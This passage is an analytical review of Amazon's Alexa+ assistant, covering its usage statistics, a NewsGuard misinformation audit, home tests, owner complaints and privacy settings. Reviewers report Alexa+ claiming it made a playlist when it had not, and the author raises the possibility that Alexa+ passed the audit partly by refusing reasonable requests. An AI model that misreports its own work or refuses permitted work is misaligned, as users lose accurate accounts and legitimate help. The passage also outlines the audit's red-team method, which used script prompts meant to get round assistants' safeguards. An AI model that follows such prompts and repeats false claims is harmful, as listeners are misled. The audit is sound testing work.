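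| February | Amazon, to GeekWire | Two to three times as much conversation | The original Alexa |
| April | Jassy | Twice as much talking, three times as many purchases on devices, 25% more music streaming, 50% more smart home use | Use before Alexa+, by implication |
| June | Rausch | Two to three times as many conversations, music listening time up 25%, recipe use up over 500% | Use before Alexa+ |
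| June | Rausch | Smart home use up 50% after a month | The same customers' earlier use |
| August | Amazon, reported by Mehta | Number on Fire TV roughly doubled | The original Alexa |

Rausch's interview appeared in June but probably took place around the end of March, shortly before Jassy's letter. Both men gave 25% for music and 50% for the smart home, most likely from the same internal data, so their entries in the table are probably not independent evidence. The figures therefore can't show whether use rose or fell between the US release and the summer.

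Amazon also reports interactions in some statements and conversations in others. If an interaction is a single request, one conversation could contain dozens. Rausch described people cooking with Alexa+ for 45 minutes, swapping ingredients and asking it to repeat a step. Amazon has not explained whether it would count such a session as one conversation or as what might be 30 interactions.

The increase in recipe use is the most striking figure, but it is probably the least informative. Rausch said use was "up over 500% of what it was before", which could mean more than five times as much or more than six. He gave no starting point, so use could still be low. For example, a household that went from asking for a recipe every two months to asking every ten days would be asking six times as often.

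It is also unclear whether the Fire TV figure measures users or usage. Mehta reported Amazon's statement that "millions of users" engage with Alexa+ on Fire TV, and that the number had roughly doubled compared with the original Alexa. The article's summary, however, refers to a doubling of usage. Amazon has since automatically upgraded compatible Fire TVs in the US, so later counts of people with access will rise even if interest does not.

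Rausch told GeekWire that, according to Amazon's internal data, 76% of what customers do with Alexa+ is unavailable in any other AI. His examples were smart home controls, family calendars, music discovery, bookings and connections to other devices and services. Amazon can fairly use this figure to distinguish Alexa+ from ChatGPT, but the original Alexa could already control lights and play music. Much of the 76% may therefore be the same household tasks as before, requested more often or more easily.

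### Whether more use means a better assistant

Brian Heater, who hosts the Automated podcast, objected to the smart home figure because the first people to get Alexa+ were probably enthusiasts, who would use any new assistant a lot. Rausch replied that Amazon had compared each customer with their own past use, and that after a month these customers were on average 50% above "their own baseline."

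This is a good answer to the objection as Heater put it. An enthusiast who gave 40 commands a day before the upgrade and 40 after it would add nothing to the increase. Rausch also plausibly explained the rise by saying that more people in each home had begun to use the devices. In his parents' house, only his father had known the right commands, but now his mother and the dog walker could control things in ordinary words. If this is typical, the increase reflects a real improvement.

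However, the figure covers people who already had many connected devices, so it may not apply to a household with one smart lamp. Comparing customers' usage before and after they got Alexa+ also does not show how it would have changed without Alexa+. For example, people use lights and heating differently in winter and summer. Some customers got Alexa+ by buying a new Echo, and a better speaker could lead them to play more music with either assistant. Amazon could separate these effects by giving Alexa+ to a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with similar customers still waiting for access. The gradual release would have made such a test fairly easy, but Amazon has not mentioned running one.

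#### Novelty

People tend to explore a new product, so their first month of use may not show their lasting habits. According to GeekWire, Amazon says engagement kept growing from week to week, with no drop after the initial novelty. Rausch also said that smart home use continued to rise after the first month.

These statements are evidence against a pure novelty effect, but how strong that evidence is depends on what Amazon measured. Total engagement will rise in almost any programme that admits new people every week, even if each person gradually loses interest. Average use per customer can also rise if the least interested people leave and are no longer counted. The most useful evidence would be usage figures for everyone who started in a particular month, including those who stopped, over the following six months or so.

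#### Repeated and unnecessary requests

The number of requests can rise because the assistant fails. For example, someone who asks for a song, gets the wrong one and tries twice more has made three requests for something a more reliable assistant would have done after one.

The design of Alexa+ may add to this effect. Rausch told Automated that his team had adopted a rule of "no dead ends", so when Alexa+ lacks a feature, it can explain itself or suggest another approach. This is friendlier and often more useful than the original Alexa's flat refusal, but it also gives customers a reason to keep talking when the task isn't done.

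Alexa+ can also reduce the number of requests by working well. A customer who asks it once to check every day that the dog has eaten no longer has to ask each day, so that customer would appear less engaged in a simple count of interactions.

Some of Amazon's measures are less affected by these problems. People are unlikely to leave the wrong music playing for hours, so the 25% rise in listening time is arguably stronger evidence than the much larger increase in conversations. A completed purchase is also a better sign of success than a request. Purchases on devices tripled, but Jassy gave no starting number, and customers might have placed some of those orders on a phone anyway.

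### Households that return to the original Alexa

Prime members can go back to the original Alexa after upgrading to Alexa+. If Amazon's averages leave out the members who do, the figures will overstate the effect of the upgrade, even if Amazon compares each remaining customer's use with their own use before the upgrade.

Suppose Amazon upgrades 100 households that each make 10 requests a day. Half like Alexa+ and keep it, and their use rises to 25 requests a day. The other half switch back and continue at 10.

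| Invented example | Households | Requests per household before | Requests per household after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Alexa+ | 50 | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Return to the original | 50 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All upgraded households | 100 | 10 | 17.5 | 1.75 |

Suppose Amazon upgraded households that all made the same number of requests. If half rejected Alexa+ and their usage didn't change, while the other half made 2.5 times as many requests, Amazon could truthfully report that Alexa+ customers make 2.5 times as many requests as before. Across all the upgraded households, the figure would be 1.75.

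The size of the gap depends on how many people switch back. If only 10 of the 100 households switched back, the overall figure would be 2.35, close enough to 2.5 that the omission would hardly matter. Rausch did not say whether his 50% includes customers who had left by the end of the month, so the share who switch back matters for interpreting his figure.

### Prime sign-ups

Amazon also reported in its second-quarter results that people in the US who have tried Alexa+ join Prime at a rate almost 25% higher. It does not name the comparison group, which is presumably customers who have not tried Alexa+. The increase is relative, so a rise from 4% to 5% would count as 25%, as would a rise from 40% to 50%.

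People who choose to try Alexa+ may already be more interested in Amazon than those who don't. Some would have joined Prime anyway. Others may have joined, as Amazon would hope, because they liked the assistant and wanted the full version without a separate subscription. The 25% probably includes both groups.

Customer Experience Dive went further, writing that Alexa+ "was part of" the double-digit growth in Prime membership that Amazon reported for the quarter. The sign-up rate does not establish this, though it may be true. Existing members cannot sign up again, so the comparison covers only non-members, and Amazon did not disclose how many of them had tried Alexa+. If few had, even a large effect on them would have added little to total membership.

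The same caution applies to Amazon's finding that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend over 40% more per order, because someone planning a large or complicated purchase has more reason to ask for help.

### The missing figures

Amazon's statements leave out four figures that would make the others much easier to interpret:

- **Active users:** how many people use Alexa+ in a typical week or month, apart from those who use only Alexa for Shopping or the original Alexa.
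- **Retention:** how many of the people who started in a given month still use it three or six months later.
- **Reversions:** what share of upgraded households went back to the original Alexa.
- **Task success:** how often Alexa+ does what the customer asked at the first attempt, and how often the original Alexa managed the same requests.

The closest Amazon has come to giving a retention figure is for one feature, which lets customers choose a personality for Alexa+, such as brief, chill or sassy. Rausch told Automated that over 90% keep the one they pick, and he called this kind of "stickiness" the best measure of such a feature's success. A retention rate for Alexa+ as a whole would be more informative than any of the increases in use.

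Amazon publishes exact audience figures for some of its other products. It reported a peak US audience of 6.5 million for one basketball game on Prime Video in the same results that gave only "hundreds of millions" for new Alexa experiences. The company may have good commercial reasons to be vaguer about a new assistant, but this makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the assistant is succeeding.

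## What outside tests show

Outsiders have directly tested how often Alexa+ gets a request right, which Amazon's usage figures do not show. Most of these tests were small. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tried to make Alexa+ repeat false news stories and failed every time. Reviewers who gave it household jobs had much more mixed results.

### The NewsGuard audit

*Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), published by NewsGuard two weeks after the US release, compared Alexa+ with ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live, the spoken versions of OpenAI's and Google's chatbots. The test used 20 false claims from NewsGuard's database, five each on health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation. One false claim was that the children of Ukrainian oligarchs were among the victims of a New Year's Day fire in the Swiss ski town of Crans-Montana.

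Each assistant received every claim in three forms: a neutral question about whether it was true, a leading question that assumed it was true and asked how or why it had happened, and a request for a script, such as a radio report, that presented it as fact. Some of the script requests included instructions meant to get around the assistant's safeguards. A response counted as a failure only if it repeated the false claim as fact, so an assistant could pass by correcting the claim or declining to answer.

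| Failures by type of prompt | Alexa+ | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question (20) | 0 | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) |
| Leading question (20) | 0 | 2 (10%) | 4 (20%) |
| Request for a script (20) | 0 | 10 (50%) | 9 (45%) |
| All prompts (60) | 0 | 13 (22%) | 14 (23%) |

NewsGuard's article gives conflicting percentages for the script requests. Its first paragraph gives 45% for ChatGPT and 50% for Gemini, and a later paragraph reverses them. The later percentages are right. They match NewsGuard's chart, as described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*, and only they fit the published totals of 13 failures for ChatGPT and 14 for Gemini. The first paragraph's percentages would give totals of 12 and 15.

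Both rivals repeated foreign disinformation more often than false claims about health or US politics. Gemini repeated it in response to 6 of 15 prompts and ChatGPT in response to 5. Gemini repeated a false health claim once, and ChatGPT never did.

### What a score of zero proves

Zero failures in 60 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, by the usual 95% standard. If Alexa+ fails on a proportion *p* of prompts like these, and each prompt is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 60 prompts, this chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. For the 20 script requests alone, the limit is about 14%.

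The real uncertainty is larger because the prompts were not independent. If Alexa+ finds a good article about the Crans-Montana fire when it answers the neutral question, it will probably find the same article when it answers the other two. If all three versions of a claim always had the same outcome, 60 prompts would contain no more information than 20, and the 14% limit would apply to the whole audit. NewsGuard also chose the claims, so they are not a random sample of the false stories people might ask about.

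Even a 5% failure rate would matter if someone were determined to misuse the assistant. A person who reworded a request ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one false script, if the attempts were independent.

The comparison with the other two assistants is more reliable. Gemini wrote a false script for nine claims where Alexa+ did not, and the reverse never happened. If the two were equally likely to fail, the chance of this would be about 1 in 500, the same as getting nine heads in nine coin tosses. For ChatGPT, with ten such claims, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. Alexa+ was almost certainly better at resisting this kind of request in February, though all three companies can change their models at any time.

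### Licensed news or a tendency to refuse

NewsGuard's subtitle credits the result to accurate news sources. Asked to explain the result, Leila Rouhi, the Amazon vice president responsible for trust and privacy on its devices, told NewsGuard about the company's news partnerships and mentioned guardrails throughout Alexa+. The audit didn't test either explanation. Blachez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't account for the differences because the companies disclose too little about their systems.

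Licensed news probably explains only a small part of the gap. ChatGPT and Gemini each repeated one of the 20 false claims when asked a neutral question, but when instructed to write scripts stating the claims, they did so for about half of them. This suggests that they usually had enough information to avoid the false claims but followed the instruction anyway. Better sources would not necessarily prevent that.

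A voice assistant can cite a reputable source and still give a wrong answer. In October 2024 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested the original Alexa and described the results in *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024). Alexa said, citing the Australian Associated Press, that the US Food and Drug Administration had found no evidence that the mpox virus exists. The news agency had published that claim to debunk it. Full Fact found five such errors in one day of testing, although Alexa also cited some fact checks accurately and said it could not help with other questions. Amazon said its systems had taken the text out of context, and it corrected the answers. Alexa+ uses different technology, but it too has to distinguish a claim from an article's verdict on it.

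Another possibility is that Alexa+ refuses many requests, including reasonable ones. An assistant that never wrote news scripts would also have scored zero on them. NewsGuard's scoring separates corrections from refusals, but the published results do not show how many of each Alexa+ gave. Alexa+ "often" explained why foreign disinformation claims were false, so it did not refuse everything. But the audit included no true stories, so it could not show whether Alexa+ would refuse those too. A fairer test of its judgement would mix true and false claims, and count both the false claims it repeated and the true ones it refused.

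Rausch gave a less accurate account of what was almost certainly this audit. He told Automated that Alexa had been "uninfluenceable", and appeared to say that the better of its two rivals had changed the facts 60% of the time. NewsGuard's highest failure rate for either rival on any type of prompt was 50%, and both had overall rates below 25%. He may have meant that the better rival stuck to the facts 60% of the time, but that doesn't match the audit either, since ChatGPT stuck to them in 78% of all prompts and Gemini in 55% of script requests. He explained Alexa's result by saying that separate systems enforce guardrails around the models. This is more convincing than his figures, because it fits the large gap on script requests better than licensed news does.

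NewsGuard's article neither discloses nor rules out a commercial relationship with Amazon. The database of claims is proprietary, which makes the full test difficult for other researchers to repeat.

### Two detailed home tests

The most detailed reviews of Alexa+ in home use reach nearly opposite verdicts. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* is mostly favourable. Its writer, Daniel Wroclawski, has more than 70 connected devices at home and got Early Access in October 2025. He used the assistant for several weeks, mainly on a four-year-old Echo Show 15, a large smart display.

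David Pogue, a former New York Times columnist, was far more critical in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, published in summer 2026. He gave Alexa+ 135 tasks on an 11-inch Echo Show Amazon had lent him, and it got about half right. Many of the tasks came from Amazon's own list of more than 50 things to try.

| Task | Consumer Reports | Pogue |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | On a par with ChatGPT and Gemini, but wrong about the day of a snowstorm | Good, though it failed a simple logic puzzle |
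| Calendar | Added an event for the first and third Tuesday of every month | Read out and moved appointments without errors |
| Uber | Got the home address and the destination wrong | Ordered a ride to Grand Central Terminal |
| Restaurants and food | Found an Italian restaurant and booked a table | Kept asking which delivery service to use after he had answered |
| Smart home | Understood indirect requests, but missed a motorised curtain for weeks | Could read a thermostat but not adjust it |

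Wroclawski and Pogue agree more than their headlines suggest. Both found the calendar excellent and general questions mostly good, but they found serious faults in errands that involve outside companies. They differ largely in what they compared Alexa+ with. Pogue compared it with Amazon's advertising, while Wroclawski compared it with the original Alexa, which had become so unreliable in his home that he had started moving his devices to other systems.

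His success rate of about half is therefore not a good estimate for an ordinary household, where many requests are for timers, lights and the radio. His list included many new and unusual features, and some of the failures had a common cause. Several song requests failed, for instance, because Alexa+ had registered his Spotify account as a free one, which does not allow requests for particular songs. Amazon told him that his experience did not reflect that of most customers and that it had begun to fix several of the bugs, but it did not give its own success rate.

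Bergmann's *Alexa+ versagt im Test* (2026) also made Pogue's result sound harsher. It told German readers that Alexa+ had failed at everything except simple chat and Uber bookings, which it handled passably, and left out the calendar, which Pogue called "rock-solid".

### Bookings and other errands

Errands are the clearest test of what Amazon calls agentic features, since the original Alexa could do few of them. When Wroclawski used Alexa+ to order an Uber, it entered the wrong home address. He then asked what his address was, and it answered correctly, so it had the right information and probably made the mistake when filling in the booking details.

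Pogue's search for a plumber failed at a simpler stage. The screen asked when he needed help and offered four answers, including "ASAP". When he said "ASAP" aloud, the assistant replied that it was "Alexa, not Shaq", apparently mistaking the word for a greeting to the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. Pogue pointed out that the software could have listened for only those four answers. The old rule-based approach would have suited this step well.

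Some advertised features did not work at all. Pogue tried on four different days to have Alexa+ make a podcast episode, without success. It also could not send text messages, although Amazon's list included texting a friend about a concert. Pogue learned that this feature was "coming soon". In Amazon's launch example, the assistant books lunch and texts a friend, which Pogue could not get it to do about a year and a half later.

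Alexa+ made mistakes even when shopping on Amazon, which should have been easier because Amazon controls both the assistant and the shop. It quoted a starting price of $639 for a laptop while the screen showed $696. When the tester asked for presents for a son who was turning 21 and liked football and video games, it displayed gifts for women.

These are single attempts, so a successful or failed booking in one review is not a reliable guide to how often bookings succeed. Still, the results suggest that customers should check the address, price and time before confirming anything that costs money.

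### Smart home, music and speed

Reviewers praise Alexa+ in the smart home mostly for understanding ordinary speech. Consumer Reports found that it could identify "the light over the sink" without the light's exact name, and that it turned on the extractor fan when Wroclawski remarked that the bathroom was damp. It also carried out several commands given in one sentence. When he asked for the garden lights to come on if a camera detected movement at night, it created a routine that ran between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. With the original Alexa, he would have had to build that routine in the app from a series of checkboxes.

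The failures tended to involve the assistant's connection to particular devices. Wroclawski had added his kitchen curtain to the Alexa app, but Alexa+ did not recognise it until weeks later. The app identified Pogue's Sonos speaker as a light, and Alexa+ repeatedly told him that he needed a Ring subscription he already had. An earlier review that M.G. Siegler quotes on his site Spyglass was also mixed. The reviewer found that the assistant designed, built and tested routines in minutes, but its connection to the smart home felt superficial and much of its power was hard to use.

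A more basic problem is that Alexa+ sometimes reports success when it has failed. When Pogue asked for a playlist of opening numbers from Broadway musicals, it played other songs, apologised, and said it had made a new playlist. It then played the finale of *Company*. The feature works only with Amazon Music, and Pogue was using Spotify. The assistant should have explained this under Amazon's "no dead ends" rule. When he asked how to see his past commands, Alexa+ directed him to buttons that did not exist, although Rausch had told Automated that Alexa needed to be an expert on itself and able to explain its own settings.

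Neither reviewer measured normal response times, so these tests can't confirm whether Amazon's work to reduce delay succeeded. Wroclawski found that the new software made his old Echo Show feel more responsive, but BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* mentions users' reports of lag. Some of the problems it lists date from Early Access. Timing the same 100 requests on both versions of Alexa would be fairly simple and much more useful than these impressions.

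### Comparison with the original Alexa

Reviewers generally agree that Alexa+ is better at conversation. The original Alexa often had trouble with the pauses, repeated words and filler sounds of Wroclawski's five-year-old son, but Alexa+ understood nearly all his requests and gave him long answers with pictures. Wirecutter's Kathryn Rath, whose trial-period review is in a Tom's Guide round-up, also had longer, more involved conversations than before. When she asked how many rocks she could eat in a day, Alexa+ told her that eating rocks was bad.

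Testers agree less about simple commands. In an early test reported by 9to5Mac, Alexa+ was noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks and ignored requests to cancel an alarm. Del Rey (2025), in *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, was more positive, although he warned readers that he was not a product reviewer. Both tests are from the trial period, and Amazon has presumably fixed some of the faults since then.

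The complaint persisted in November 2026. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), the German technology writer Martin Thalberg explains why he turned Alexa+ off after a week. He had used Alexa for years on several Echo devices for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and the radio. He thought Amazon had made the assistant cleverer but spoiled the things that already worked. This is an opinion piece about one home, and the German service was still in Early Access, but the article supports the earlier finding.

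The pattern makes sense because someone who has learned the original Alexa's commands gains little from an assistant that understands looser language, and loses out if it becomes even slightly less predictable. A child or guest who never learned the commands has much more to gain. Google's customers face a similar trade-off. A reviewer for Android Authority asked Gemini on a smart speaker for two football scores. It gave a plain result for Real Madrid, but described a thrilling match before giving Barcelona's score. The reviewer preferred the older Google Assistant's reliable, monotone answers.

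None of this is a controlled comparison, in which a tester gives both versions the same requests on the same device. Specialist laboratories could run one, but getting access to Alexa+ can be an obstacle. The testing site RTINGS could not install it for its *Amazon Echo Studio 2025 Speaker Review* and had to assess the microphone with the original Alexa. The speaker recognised commands very well, even in noisy rooms, but this result does not test Alexa+.

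### Comparison with Google's and Apple's assistants

Alexa+ seems to be better than Google's Gemini at controlling smart home devices. AInauten News' *Google built a great smart speaker, but Gemini isn't ready for it* (2026) summarises a review in The Verge, whose reviewer preferred Alexa+ on the Echo Dot Max after five days of testing because its smart home controls were more dependable. This is a second-hand account of one reviewer's home, but dependability is arguably what matters most for such controls.

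Tom's Guide's *Google Home Speaker review*, from about the same time, finds less difference between the two assistants and calls both "very capable". The reviewer preferred Amazon's hardware for the smart home because the Echo Dot Max can detect temperature, light and whether someone is in the room, and routines can use those readings. Gemini answered most of his questions correctly but, like Alexa+, made an error about a recent event. It said that France had not played on a day when it had just beaten Iraq in the World Cup, then corrected itself when he asked if it was sure.

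There is less evidence on general knowledge. Tom's Guide's *I tested Gemini vs. Alexa+ with the same 5 prompts* describes Alexa+ as suited to voice and everyday convenience, and Gemini 3 as suited to deep reasoning. Five prompts are too few to rank them reliably. Even if the two assistants were equally good and every prompt had a winner, one of them would win 4–1 or 5–0 in three out of eight such tests on average.

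Apple's Siri did better than Alexa+ on two small points. It could always operate the curtain that Alexa+ missed, and it solved Pogue's logic puzzle, as did ChatGPT and Claude. Pogue asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 feet away, and Alexa+ told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. These results do not show that Siri is the better assistant overall, and both predate the AI version of Siri that Apple planned to release in autumn 2026.

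### Academic studies

Academic researchers have published very little on people's experiences with Alexa+. Two studies from 2026 examine users who might benefit from it, but neither tests it.

In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026) asked 20 deaf and hard of hearing adults to complete ten tasks on an Echo Show in each of three ways: speaking to Alexa directly, speaking to a trained researcher who repeated their words to it, and using a touchscreen on which a language model, ChatGPT, suggested commands. The usability scores did not differ significantly, and participants disagreed about which method they liked. With only 20 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It used a language model only in the touchscreen interface, so the results do not show whether Alexa+ would understand deaf speakers any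 better.

*Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) followed one adult with Down syndrome who used the original Alexa in Italian for nine months. In most months the participant had between 600 and 850 interactions with it, mostly to play music and control the device. The share of commands that were repeats after a failure fell from about 20% early on to less than 10% by the end. The participant completed the task after 1,280 of 1,350 spoken reminders, including all 270 for medication. Earlier, when a caregiver gave the medication reminders, the participant had followed an estimated 50% of them. With one participant and no comparison group, the study cannot show how much of this change Alexa caused.

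The original Alexa's weaknesses became more obvious as the participant grew confident and began to ask follow-up questions. It treated most of them as new requests and lost track of the conversation. Senette suggests that assistants built on language models, including Alexa+, could help with this, but notes that evidence of their accessibility for people with Down syndrome is "still largely unavailable". Research on these assistants would also need to check whether they keep what worked in the original. The participant had learned which words it responded to, and that kind of learning depends on the same words having the same effect each time.

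## What owners report about upgrades and privacy

Around the end of 2025, Amazon began automatically moving many Prime members' Echo devices to Alexa+, and anyone who preferred the original Alexa had to switch back. Owners began complaining about the new assistant almost immediately. Worries about Alexa's recordings are much older, but they are more serious with Alexa+ because people can also share emails, documents and personal notes with it.

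### The automatic upgrades

PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on 30 December that Prime members were receiving emails about the upgrade to Alexa+. Two weeks later, Bonifield (2026) described similar reports from Reddit's Alexa forum in *Amazon has started automatically upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus*, an article for The Verge. Vice reproduced the notice, which also appeared on Echo devices before the upgrade. In it, Amazon told members that they got Alexa+ for free and that the company would update the devices registered to their account. It said the upgrade "won't require any action from you" and that members could return to the original Alexa by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+".

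Members therefore had a choice only after the upgrade. Make Tech Easier's *Amazon’s Forcing Alexa Plus On Prime Members* confirms that they could not decline it in advance. Some people still felt that the upgrade had come without warning, perhaps because the email went to someone other than the person who used the speaker.

PiunikaWeb thought Amazon had made the switch because too few people were opting in. That is possible, but the general US release, then only weeks away, would also have been reason enough. Amazon evidently did not upgrade everyone, since it still tells many Prime members on its help pages to activate Alexa+ themselves.

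### Going back to the original Alexa

Reverting still worked in early November 2026, at least in Germany, where mobiFlip's Martin Thalberg switched Alexa+ off after a week. Amazon tells US customers to say "End Alexa+". Owners have also successfully used "exit Alexa Plus" and, during the trial period, "end Early Access". According to Make Tech Easier, the command may take several attempts, and Alexa may respond by promoting the upgrade. Customers can also type the request in the Alexa app.

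Sources disagree on whether one command reverts every device on the account. Make Tech Easier says it does, while PiunikaWeb reported that owners had to give the command on each device. Amazon's instructions are unclear on this, so owners may want to check each speaker. A home with Echo devices registered to different adults could also easily have both versions of Alexa at once. Alexa+ does not support switching between accounts, so Amazon recommends that every adult in an Amazon Family, its arrangement for sharing benefits, upgrade from their own account.

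Apart from the new features, a few things change when a customer leaves:

- Follow Up Mode stays on. This setting lets people make another request without repeating the wake word, and Amazon turns it on for compatible devices when they join Alexa+. Someone who reverts for the sake of privacy may therefore have a speaker that listens for longer after each answer than it did before the upgrade, unless they turn the setting off.
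- Any subscription to Photo Gallery Unlimited, a paid feature for the Echo Show, ends automatically, according to Amazon's *Manage Your Photo Gallery Unlimited Subscription*.
- One owner complained of being "flooded with ads" after going back, as Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) reported. A single complaint cannot show whether leaving Alexa+ caused the ads.

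Amazon has a reason to keep the original Alexa running for now, because some older devices cannot run Alexa+.

### The complaints and how much they show

Some of the most persistent complaints were about the new voice. Many owners found it too chatty or too human, especially for timers, alarms and the weather. PiunikaWeb (2026) described a popular workaround, asking Alexa for a "relaxing" voice. Owners disagreed about whether this restored the old voice or only gave the closest match. Amazon's *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses* supports the second view, describing "Feminine 2, relaxed" as an "enhanced version of the original voice". Owners have to change the voice separately on each device.

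Other owners reported practical faults. PiunikaWeb's December article mentions problems with routines, skills and having Kindle books read aloud. TechRepublic found complaints about lag and misunderstood commands, but also owners who were pleased with the upgrade. *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices* (Schmid, August 2026) lists privacy, intrusive advertisements and erratic performance among the reasons people give up Alexa altogether, so not all of this discontent began with Alexa+.

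The half-dozen January articles cover the same Reddit threads, so they are not independent sources. TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* credits The Verge with spotting the story, and The Verge had found it on Reddit. Several of the other outlets also found their complaints there.

Still, forum posts can be good evidence that a problem exists. Members' screenshots established the exact wording of Amazon's notice, and when several strangers describe the same fault in a routine, the fault is probably real. But the posts don't show how common a problem is. Amazon said tens of millions of people had joined Alexa+ by February. If the upgrade had broken something for one customer in a thousand, at least 20,000 people would have had reason to complain, enough to produce a lot of posts about a rare problem. The posts could also make a problem look rarer than it is, since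 plenty of people put up with a slower speaker, or switch back, without writing about it.

The complaints are most useful to people deciding whether to upgrade, who can check whether they rely on the features that failed for others.

### What Alexa records

An Echo device listens for the sound pattern of its wake word and, by default, sends nothing to Amazon until it detects that pattern. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the device then shows a light or plays a sound and begins sending a recording to Amazon's cloud, where a more powerful system checks for the wake word again. If the second check does not find it, Alexa stops processing the audio and ends the stream. Otherwise, Amazon's software produces a text transcript and uses it to respond.

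An Alexa device sometimes mistakes another word or sound for the wake word, which Amazon calls a false wake. In *Garner v. Amazon*, a lawsuit over Alexa recordings, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington put the rate at roughly one in every million decisions a device makes about whether to wake (*Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A device makes about 2.4 million such decisions a month, so it will wake by mistake two or three times. A household with four speakers could expect about ten false wakes a month.

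The order also gives a rate of about one in 100 recordings. This is consistent with the first figure if a device makes around 240 recordings a month, or eight a day. Amazon declined to describe false wakes publicly as "very rare" because most people would eventually experience one.

These figures come from a case that began in 2021, so they mainly describe the original Alexa. Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode, which can also cause errors. Amazon's FAQ gives the example of someone who asks Alexa a question and then speaks to another person in the room. Alexa may treat the remark as another request and record it. On some Echo Show models, people can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word when the camera detects that they are facing the screen. Amazon gives no error rate for either feature.

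### What Amazon keeps and what customers can delete

Amazon's main argument on privacy is that customers can see and control the data it holds. In the Alexa Privacy section of the app, or on the web, they can play back their recordings, read the transcripts and delete either. They can also set both to be deleted automatically after three or 18 months. These controls are fairly extensive, but deleting a recording does not delete everything Alexa has learned from it.

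| Information | What the customer can do | What Amazon may still keep |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings | Delete them, set automatic deletion, or choose not to save them | AI systems it has already trained on them |
| Transcripts and typed requests | Delete them or set automatic deletion | Orders, reminders, preferences and records of completed tasks |
| Emails, documents and images shared with Alexa | Delete the attachment | Extracted text, image descriptions and summaries |
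| Smart home history | Delete it or set automatic deletion | Device names and types; in some cases, general patterns of use |
| Voice ID, a model of a person's voice | Delete it in the app | Recordings from ordinary conversations, until the customer deletes them |

Under the strictest setting for recordings, "Don't save recordings", Amazon deletes the audio once it has processed the request but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in the conversation. Customers who want the transcript gone sooner have to delete it themselves. The setting also disables voice ID.

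#### Memory and sharing

Alexa+ uses past conversations to personalise its answers. If someone mentions liking Thai food, it may consider this when it next recommends a restaurant. Customers can also ask it to remember particular facts, using a feature called Remember This, and review the notes in the privacy settings. They should probably be careful about what they store, because anyone who uses the household's devices may be able to access the notes.

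Amazon can share some of this information with the outside developers of skills. They do not receive voice recordings, but on Alexa+ they may receive relevant details from earlier conversations. In Amazon's example, a customer who has discussed snorkelling gear and beaches asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, and Alexa may pass those details on so that the skill can choose suitable songs. If the customer later deletes the conversation from Amazon's servers, the developer may still have a copy of those details.

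#### Training

Amazon also uses recordings, transcripts and typed requests to train its machine learning models. Employees or contractors review what the company calls an "extremely small sample" to check, for instance, whether Alexa heard "Boston" when the customer said "Austin". A separate setting lets customers manage how Amazon uses their voice recordings to improve services and develop new features. Amazon describes this setting as applying to voice recordings, so it may not cover typed requests or documents.

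Deleting data has the least effect on training. Amazon may keep using a system trained on someone's data after deleting that data. This is normal for machine learning, since it is difficult to remove the influence of one person's recordings from a trained model, but a customer who objects to training needs to change the setting before it happens.

### The end of on-device processing

Some owners could once keep their recordings from reaching Amazon by turning on "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that made the device process the audio itself. According to The Washington Times (2025), the setting was available on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15. Amazon withdrew it on 28 March 2025, about a month after unveiling Alexa+, and moved anyone still using it to "Don't save recordings".

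In an email to customers, quoted in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, Amazon linked the change to its new generative AI features, which "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". This is plausible for Alexa+, whose larger models would not run on a small speaker. It is a weaker reason for removing the setting for people who only wanted the original Alexa, which had worked with it before.

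The change affected few people directly. Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reporting, reports that less than 0.03% of customers used the setting. But that figure is a poor measure of how much people care about privacy, because Amazon offered the setting only in the US and on those few models, and many owners had probably never heard of it.

Critics objected mainly that owners had to let Amazon save their recordings or lose some of Alexa's features. The Conversation (2025) argued that Amazon had disabled two privacy features, since customers who refused to have their recordings saved would also lose personalisation. A blog post, *Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature*, quotes similar press criticism that refusing meant giving up a feature central to the new Alexa.

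The critics have the better argument on this point, because on-device processing kept the audio in the house and owners did not have to trust Amazon to delete it. Under "Don't save recordings", the audio goes to Amazon, and owners depend on the company's systems to remove it. Even Local Voice Control, which lets some Echo devices operate lights and plugs during an internet outage, sends the recording to the cloud once the connection returns.

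### Children

Amazon Kids is a separate version of Alexa for children, with stories, games and answers meant for younger listeners. It turns off voice purchases from Amazon and lets parents choose whom a child can call. US law requires a parent's permission before a child under 13 can use it. Parents can review and delete the child's recordings the same way they do their own.

On a shared speaker, Alexa can switch to the children's version when it recognises a child's voice. If it does not recognise the voice, the child gets the ordinary assistant without parental controls. Parents can avoid this by turning on Amazon Kids for the whole device, though everyone who uses it will then get the children's version.

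A parent who chooses "Don't save recordings", the most private setting for recordings, disables voice ID. The speaker then can't recognise the child, so the parent loses one of the two ways of applying parental controls.

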